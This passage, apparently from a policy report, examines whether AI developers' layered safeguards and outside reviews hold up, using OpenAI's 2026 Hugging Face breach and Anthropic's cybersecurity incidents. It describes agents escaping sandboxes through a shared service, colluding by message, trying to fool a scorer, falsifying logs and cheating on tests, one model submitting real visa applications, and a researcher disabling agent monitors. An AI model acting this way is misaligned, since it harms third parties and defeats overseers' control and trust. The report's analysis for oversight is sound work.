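| What it covers | The whole system and its setting | Risks from the company's models | Reinforcement learning |

However, the guidelines mostly describe what a developer should do and write down. A company could complete every item without explaining why a particular run was safe enough to continue. It might report that 50 attempts to escape the sandbox had failed, but it would still have to argue that the attackers were at least as capable as the model would be by the end of the run. The blogger thezvi thinks following all the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice but doubts that it would make a safety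 case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because of a worry about relying on a list of the remaining risks.

OpenAI's guidelines also start at reinforcement learning, by which time a developer has usually chosen the model's architecture and most of its training data. Two of the York engineers' examples involve those choices. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover use by OpenAI's own staff or by customers either.

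OpenAI went further in November, saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before it moves to customer use. Seven weeks earlier it had called full safety cases an aspiration, so the first ones may fall well short of the standard it set itself. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, outside assessors have also begun work that OpenAI describes as "complementing our safety cases".

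A review at each stage is not yet one continuous argument, which matters because the reasons for thinking a model safe change between stages. OpenAI says that during training it relies heavily on isolation, including keeping models off the live internet, because it can't yet fully trust them to behave well. A model that employees or customers use for practical work has much more access. Evidence that it couldn't escape during training does little to show whether it will misuse that access, and OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on other controls. In a continuous case, the company would list the claims that stop being true when the model leaves isolation and show what replaces each one.

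OpenAI's guidelines for training therefore address the engineers' complaint about timing better than anything in Anthropic's August report. Following them could stop a dangerous run before there is a finished model to test, and they give people a reason to examine how training produces bad behaviour. But they don't address the complaint about missing arguments. For that, OpenAI would have to publish a safety case for an actual run, with sensitive details removed if necessary, so that outsiders could see what it claimed, how much risk it accepted and why it thought the evidence was enough.

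## Are the layers of protection independent, and did they hold in 2026?

No frontier developer appears to have published evidence that its layers of protection fail independently. During tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers. The companies had switched some layers off for the tests, and others failed or were missing. A developer's safety case can list many layers and the protection can still be weak, because layers multiply each other's effect only if they fail independently.

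### How one weakness can defeat three layers

Suppose a company has three filters against misuse, and each misses 10% of hostile requests. If the filters fail independently, then out of 10,000 hostile requests, 1,000 get past the first filter, 100 get past the second, and 10, or 0.1%, get past all three.

Now suppose the company trained all three filters on the same examples, which left out one kind of attack. If 5% of hostile requests are of that kind, 500 of the 10,000 get past every filter. Each filter still misses 1,000 requests in total, so it also misses 500 of the remaining 9,500, or 1 in 19. If those other misses are independent, only one or two more requests get past all three filters (9,500 × 1/19³ ≈ 1.4). In total, about 501 requests, or 5%, get through, which is fifty times as many as before.

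To find the problem, the company would have to run the same attacks against all three filters and count how often they fail together, because each filter tested alone misses 10% in both cases. A fourth filter trained on the same examples would let the same 500 requests through, while one that missed 10% independently of the others would cut the total to about 50.

The 5% is also optimistic if attackers learn from experience. Someone who discovers the shared weakness can use it in every attempt.

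The same reasoning applies to techniques for preventing misalignment. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique may well fail to make a system safe. They point out that if every technique had the same failure modes, using several would give no more protection than using one. For example, a deceptively aligned model, which hides its real aims, could earn good ratings from both human graders and an AI grader that applies the same rules, so a developer using both would not have two independent layers. This kind of analysis can identify which techniques are likely to fail together, but a developer would still have to measure how often its own techniques do.

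### The layers that developers report

Anthropic's plan against misuse combines access controls, filters, later monitoring and a procedure for fixing new weaknesses. In its August technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI describes three layers of protection that apply when customers use its models. Classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests before they reach the model, the model has standing instructions to stay within bounds, and in "auto-review" a second model checks any action that needs special permission.

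Developers use a different set of layers for agents under test. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, blocked direct access to the internet and monitored the surrounding network for suspicious activity. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, reviews of code changes and monitoring.

OpenAI's experiments after the breach are the closest thing to published evidence on how the layers perform. In preliminary results, the instructions and software that customers get could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI reported them separately, like the 10% for each filter in the example, so they don't show whether the layers are independent. To find out, the company could take the dangerous actions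 that still occur under the customer instructions and count how many auto-review misses.

When one AI model checks another, the two may fail in the same cases. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed what the agents had done at Hugging Face using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that some of those agents ran on. The analysing model often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. In one case, an agent with stolen credentials proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as harmless. The analysing model didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and when the investigators had another copy review the case, it suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. They found no sign that either copy was lying. This happened in an investigation, not in a live monitoring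 system, but a monitor with the same habit would tend to fail when an agent had a persuasive excuse.

In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and that AI systems assessing other models have misbehaved, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. In its August risk report, Anthropic rates its safeguards as "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has a hidden fault that affects its behaviour everywhere. The lower rating makes sense because a monitor built from the same model could have the same fault.

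### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The table combines accounts from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues.

| Layer | What OpenAI intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Block dangerous requests | OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
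| The models' training | Keep agents to the assigned task | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway |
| Separation between agents | Make each agent work alone | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
| Network barrier | Keep agents off the internet | Agents got online |
| Monitoring and response | Detect and stop suspicious activity | Staff received alerts before the breach but let testing continue or resume |

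The barrier between agents and the internet and the separation of agents from each other both failed through one shared service. OpenAI had provided it so that agents could install software without going online. Agents used it to leave messages for each other, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. This is a common-cause failure, as with the single detector at the level crossing.

OpenAI first patched the flaws one at a time. After agents took control of the service and it crashed in early July, staff rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day, and later exploited a different flaw. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, gaining administrator-level access to part of its systems and copying four private code repositories. OpenAI then removed the service from that environment entirely,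 which eliminated the shared weakness.

The earlier holes in containment probably also weakened the models' training. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and that training had rewarded some of them for exploiting their surroundings. Such behaviour became more common over part of one training run, and the research model later used similar tricks during testing. A developer that counts containment and alignment as separate layers should therefore check whether a failure in one has led, through training, to a failure in the other.

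Monitoring failed for a different reason. The alarm worked, but people decided to continue the test. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the main attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the significance of the messages.

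Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, five days before OpenAI named its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had taken its data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after another alert.

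OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. But its own figures suggest these events were connected. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they could work, and OpenAI had deliberately given some of them far more working time than its customers get. Estimating the chance of such an incident by multiplying the probabilities of the three events would be a mistake, just as it would be for three filters that are not independent.

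The breach is evidence about testing, where a company runs its most capable models with the fewest safeguards and depends most heavily on containment. It doesn't show that the protections in customers' products fail, because, as OpenAI fairly points out, these agents lacked those protections.

### Anthropic's tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic's network barrier was missing from the start. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to the stock market filing, the sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one session, an early model obtained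 administrator access and read someone's personal information.

One false belief, that the test was offline, undermined several layers at once. It hid the missing network barrier. Running the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests, therefore seemed safe. The belief also gave the models a reason to treat real computers as practice targets, which weakened whatever restraint their training had given them.

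The false instructions don't fully explain what the models did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in system cards. An engineer who had listed them in a hazard register would have had reason to check the network barrier before each test.

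Anthropic itself found the incidents, but only by looking back through its records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. That search missed a set of transcripts, including one of a January incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Claude might share a blind spot with the models it was reviewing, but it recognised the known incidents, which is some evidence that the method works.

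Correct configuration would not have prevented every incident. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test without cybersecurity safeguards, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Another model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

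METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count can't show how often the layers fail, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or how many attempts the layers stopped.

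### How the investigations compare with aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airliner crashes in the United States. It is a government agency separate from the airline, the manufacturer and the aviation regulator. OpenAI wrote one of the two main reports on the Hugging Face breach. Wijk and Cotra of METR wrote the other with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

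| | NTSB investigation | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate agency with a legal mandate | The company investigated itself, with advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | Three outsiders, unpaid, working by invitation |
| Access | Can compel evidence and testimony | The company's own staff, systems and records | Six days on site, with data that OpenAI supplied |
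| Organisational causes | Covered | Describes missed warnings but gives few reasons for them | Out of scope |
| Follow-up | Publishes recommendations, and the regulator must reply | The company's own plan, reviewed by its internal safety group and board committee | OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope |

METR and Redwood's investigation was more thorough than its six days might suggest. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts it had selected, then a much larger set after they noted the limits of the first. They estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. However, they could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that took them some time to notice.

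OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

The reports also differ on whether the records of agents' actions are reliable. OpenAI wrote that the attempts it observed to falsify these records had not affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received, although all were small and obvious experiments. The two statements may refer to different logs. An investigator with full access could settle the question, which matters because monitors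 and investigators both depend on these records.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report, though the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They noted, for example, that OpenAI had withheld some details about how the main model was trained and used. Unlike NTSB investigators, they needed the company's invitation. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging such invitations in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

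The largest gap concerns organisational causes. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. The NTSB also investigated why factory workers had left the bolts out, and blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. The equivalent questions at OpenAI are why the on-call staff let the June test continue, whether they knew what colleagues had seen in May, and who had the authority to stop it. OpenAI now promises to clarify who can make such decisions, which suggests that responsibility was unclear, but it doesn't explain why in its report. METR and Redwood had agreed not to cover how effective the safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training.

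*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour risk giving the company a defence. The evidence about the June alert supports this argument, since a person, not an agent, decided to continue. Studying the agents' behaviour is still useful, because OpenAI also needs to know why its models ignored limits they understood.

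Official inquiries may yet answer the questions about management. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, accused OpenAI of redacting important details and recklessly continuing its tests, and asked for documents by 1 October. These bodies can be more forceful than an invited reviewer, but many are looking for broken laws. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

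Anthropic's incidents have had less outside scrutiny so far. The company said in August it planned an independent review by METR. METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Who follows up

OpenAI's plan after the breach is much closer to what engineers mean by defence in depth. The company now says each security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. For high-risk tests, it promises two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of computers, so an agent that gets past the first still has to get past the second.

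The plan also changes how people respond to alarms. If staff who receive a severe alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is more important than OpenAI's newer system for monitoring models' reasoning, which the company says would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier alert alone might not have helped, given what happened after the June alert. An outsider could check whether staff follow the rule by comparing the times of alerts and pauses, and by triggering a test alert without warning.

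The aviation regulator must answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days, and the NTSB publicly tracks the response. The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt a recommendation, but the public can see who refused. Frontier developers have no equivalent duty. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI wants governments to require both for serious incidents, include near misses, and check that developers carry out their planned fixes.

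In October, the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for disclosure, while federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training, according to Hoefer. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a five-member investigation board with the power to subpoena witnesses. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the board would review attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it might have had no authority over the breach at Hugging Face.

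## Who checked developers' safety claims before autumn 2026?

Before autumn 2026, outsiders tested frontier models and reviewed some of the companies' arguments about risk, but there appears to be no public outside audit of whether a developer had kept the promises in its safety framework. METR did much of the published review work at the companies' invitation, including after the breach of Hugging Face. Its reviews found errors, some of which Anthropic corrected. But the reviews started after the models were in use, and Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing them.

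### Four kinds of checking

People often use "audit" or "evaluation" for any of four activities, illustrated here with the invented coding agent. A tester tries to make the agent delete a live customer record and reports how often it does. A reviewer reads the company's report on the agent's risks and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An auditor checks whether the company kept its promise to attempt a dummy deletion every month by asking to see the twelve dated results. A certifier decides whether the agent meets a published standard and can withdraw the certificate if the agent stops meeting it.

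If the company skipped eight of its twelve monthly checks, an auditor would report it, but a tester would have no reason to notice, and the agent might still pass every test. The company might also carry out all twelve checks and satisfy the auditor even though the checks were too easy to catch anything.

| Activity | Question | Example before autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release |
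| Reviewing a risk report | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports |
| Auditing compliance | Did the company do what it promised? | Anthropic promised one, but there is no public record of it |
| Certifying a system | Does the system meet the standard for its use? | No equivalent of an aircraft's safety certificate |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more broadly, to mean using non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Such an audit would include some testing and some review, and would cover the whole company, including models that only employees use and how managers make safety decisions. Covering the whole company matters because testing a model can't reveal some weaknesses, such as the advice that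 let OpenAI's test continue after the June alert.

### What independence requires

A reviewer who sees only what a company selects can judge the company's argument but may miss what it left out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to inspect models' internals, training processes and records of decisions, and to interview staff, as far as the audit's purpose requires. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

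Auditors with good access may still lack independence. An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy, and a company that can choose its auditor may look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, and that standard terms of engagement make it harder to shop for a favourable opinion. They also want a body that checks auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one for auditors of American companies' accounts.

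Reviewers also need the freedom to publish. If outsiders write six favourable reviews and four unfavourable ones, and companies block three of the unfavourable ones, the public sees six favourable reviews out of seven, even if every reviewer was honest. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

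Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company. By level 4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

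Suppose a company claims to monitor all its AI agents. At level 1, an auditor might read a description of the monitoring and ask questions about it. At level 2, she might inspect the logs and interview the people who respond to alerts. At level 4, she would have to establish that the company was not running unmonitored agents on hidden computers.

Brundage and colleagues rate the best practice of early 2026 at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons. Several of them work for organisations that already assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they might benefit if companies bought or invited more audits. But their low rating of current practice is more credible because it also applies to their own organisations' work.

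### Checks inside the companies

Internal auditors normally report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve AI companies 0% for internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. None of the twelve promised not to interfere with the findings of outside assessors.

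Anthropic's high score is for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is not an independent checker. Under Anthropic's current policy, the officer oversees the policy's implementation, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and decides with the chief executive whether each risk report is adequate, so someone else has to check the officer's work.

Employees provide part of that check because they can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer. At least one board member receives any complaint about the officer, and the board gets a quarterly update on all reports. An employee may notice a lapse that no visitor would find, but the system works only if someone recognises the violation and is willing to report it.

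Anthropic has loosened one of its internal checks. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would give comprehensive feedback on each risk report. In version 3.4, it promises to seek comprehensive internal feedback but no longer says that the reviewers will be separate from the report's writers. They may still be separate in practice, but an auditor could not hold the company to that.

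### The compliance review that Anthropic promised

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised an audit in the narrow sense, and versions 3.0 and 3.4 retain that promise. About once a year, the company is supposed to commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures, not whether its judgements about risk were right.

There is no public record of such a review. Anthropic's public history of the policy, as updated on 26 May 2026, does not mention one, although it records much smaller events, such as a change to the company's procedure for reporting violations. The only compliance check it describes is one that Anthropic carried out on itself in October 2024.

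Anthropic's policy commits it to commissioning a review but not to publishing it, so the company may have kept its promise with a private review. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. Anthropic could settle the matter without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the reviewer's name, the date and a list of the commitments the reviewer checked.

Outsiders can easily check some of those commitments but not others. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can check the publication dates. It also promises to share each unredacted report with at least 200 employees and to update the board every quarter on reports of violations, but only someone with access to internal records could confirm that it does.

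### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic has written much more detailed rules for reviews of its risk reports. It introduced them in version 3.0, in February 2026, and called the reviews an experiment because there were no established organisations or procedures for them.

Under these rules, Anthropic gives the reviewer a copy of the report, removing only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks the reviewer to respond publicly within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the report's information and reasoning, explains any disagreements, recommends ways to reduce the risk, and judges whether Anthropic was right to withhold parts of the report from the public. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. Reviewers must protect confidential information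 but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

On paper, this covers most of what independence requires, but a full review is compulsory only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version must omit so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusion. GovAI calls the capability condition "a very high bar". Anthropic did not announce that it had met this threshold until November 2026, so the reviews METR published in the spring appear to have been voluntary.

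The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body set up to represent the public interest, gained more power over these reviews in April 2026. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about its choice of reviewers. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for that choice, and the Trust can request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions hold. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can now insist on a review that Anthropic's managers would prefer to avoid, but the review can be private, so the public may learn nothing from it.

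Version 3.4, from July 2026, lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers as long as every part goes to at least one of them. This is reasonable because few organisations have expertise in both biological weapons and automated research. But a reviewer may accept an assumption that another has found weak, and nobody outside the company has to see the whole argument.

The same version also ended Anthropic's promise to give the final unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic now promises them to at least 200 people and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. The company says that as it grows, some information is too sensitive to share so widely. But it also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading, and fewer people may now be able to do so.

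Outside reviewers receive a report at about the same time as the board and the Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. Until then, a reviewer may persuade the company to correct a report but will usually be too late to influence the executives' original decision.

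### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In spring 2026, METR published two more reviews, both concerning Claude Opus 4.6. One covered a new sabotage report, and the other covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report.

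| | Sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| METR's official review began | 11 February | 6 March |
| METR published its review | 12 March | 8 May |
| View of the conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| View of the evidence | Several supporting claims were weak | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| Issues METR dropped after revisions, made or expected | 2 significant, 6 minor | 1 significant, 1 minor |
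| Changes required before publication | METR reworded one point to protect confidential information | None |

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and a draft of the company's internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of the reviewers' questions. METR agreed that it was reasonable to withhold the five passages, although it thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one of them with little downside.

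METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests. METR recorded its own view as "uncertain", partly because Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests as artificial. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the tests had missed. For example, while measuring the models' abilities, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

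Anthropic's private answers let METR revise its assessment in ways that readers of the public report could not. METR had been concerned by how well Opus 4.6 did in an experiment on completing suspicious tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then disclosed that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the company's other experiments.

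METR also recommended that Anthropic increase its monitoring of activity in Claude Code, its coding tool, from about 10% to nearly 100%. METR thought this could make it meaningfully easier to tell whether models were misbehaving.

#### The survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of the evidence on automated research. Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of its autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show how capable Opus 4.6 was. The company instead relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

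Three of the 16 employees first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, as METR (2026) pointed out in its original review, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", which it defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. Even 16 honest answers of "unlikely" would therefore not have shown that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

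Contacting only the five employees with worrying answers could also bias the result. If any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. METR also criticised the survey's wording, because one table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

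A second objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could speed up dramatically before research was fully automated, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested the model was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but the evidence from public use existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. A company could not rely on such evidence when deciding whether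 to release a model that might cause a catastrophe in its first weeks of use.

The review was also partly out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic by then had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to state what would make their findings invalid. METR did this by limiting its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

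#### What changed, and what Anthropic could have blocked

Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response to METR's criticisms. METR had objected, for example, that the company's argument focused on misalignment arising from reinforcement learning, though it might also arise earlier in training. METR dropped this objection after the revision. In the section on automated research, METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements.

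METR published its reviews of both the original and revised documents, and recommended that readers refer to the review of the original sabotage report (METR, 2026). This is good practice, because a reader who saw only the later version might think Anthropic's first draft was stronger than it was. The revisions METR lists improved the explanation of the evidence, but they do not show that Anthropic changed how it used or released Opus 4.6.

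Anthropic could block publication of either review entirely. It also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. METR accepted these terms because the process was still a pilot, and says it wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. The veto is harder to justify for the second review, because by the time that review began, Anthropic's policy said that reviewers in a full outside review would be free to publish anything that wasn't confidential.

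METR is more independent financially. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for this work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. But it still needs the companies' cooperation for its next project. METR (2025) also reported that it had continued to help AI companies develop their safety frameworks. That is a reason for someone else to judge whether those frameworks are good enough, but it matters less when METR examines the evidence in a risk report.

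### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, came closer to a level 2 audit as Brundage and colleagues define it. METR chose its own question and investigated it at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than responding to one company's argument about one model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used AI agents.

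METR examined whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. Its evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one of which was to hack METR's own systems), and incidents that companies had reported to it privately.

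METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reassuring part of this conclusion holds only if the company investigates. The attack on Hugging Face two months later showed that a company able to find and stop its agents might not try to do so in time, though it was not clearly a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since OpenAI had started the agents itself.

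As part of the project, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its agents. The researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. METR found that the most capable models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, and concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do what the researcher had done.

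That conclusion holds only if the models' written reasoning is a fair guide to what they are doing. METR ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, but it also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. An auditor would have to examine the training records to check those statements.

METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. This is METR's judgement of its own work, but METR clearly had broader access than in its reviews of Anthropic's documents. It also argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more useful for misalignment than assessments tied to each release, because a model can do harm inside a company before customers use it.

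METR's pilot still depended on the companies' consent, and only four took part. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the pilot also included a private report for each company, so the companies may know about weaknesses that the public does not. Because METR chose which danger to study, its public report is not evidence that the four companies kept the promises in their frameworks.

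### Testing by government institutes

Governments have checked safety claims mainly by testing models. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published results from their joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Government testers have some advantages over a non-profit, because they don't depend on donations or developers' fees and can consult officials with secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

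But the companies gave the institutes access voluntarily, and the institutes published both sets of results after the models were available. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, can't block a release, and it said when it began testing that it did not aim to declare any system safe. A company's announcement that a government institute has tested its model therefore doesn't mean that the institute approved it.

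Testing is also harder when a model refuses a task, because the tester may not learn whether it could have done the task or how it would have behaved. Anthropic acknowledged in its sabotage report that earlier models had sometimes refused tasks related to AI safety research, especially in the British institute's tests. Opus 4.6 refused much less often. METR at first objected that this improvement meant little without an explanation of its cause. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic gave it an explanation in private, but the public cannot judge whether that explanation was good.

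## How independent are the evaluators now working inside the companies?

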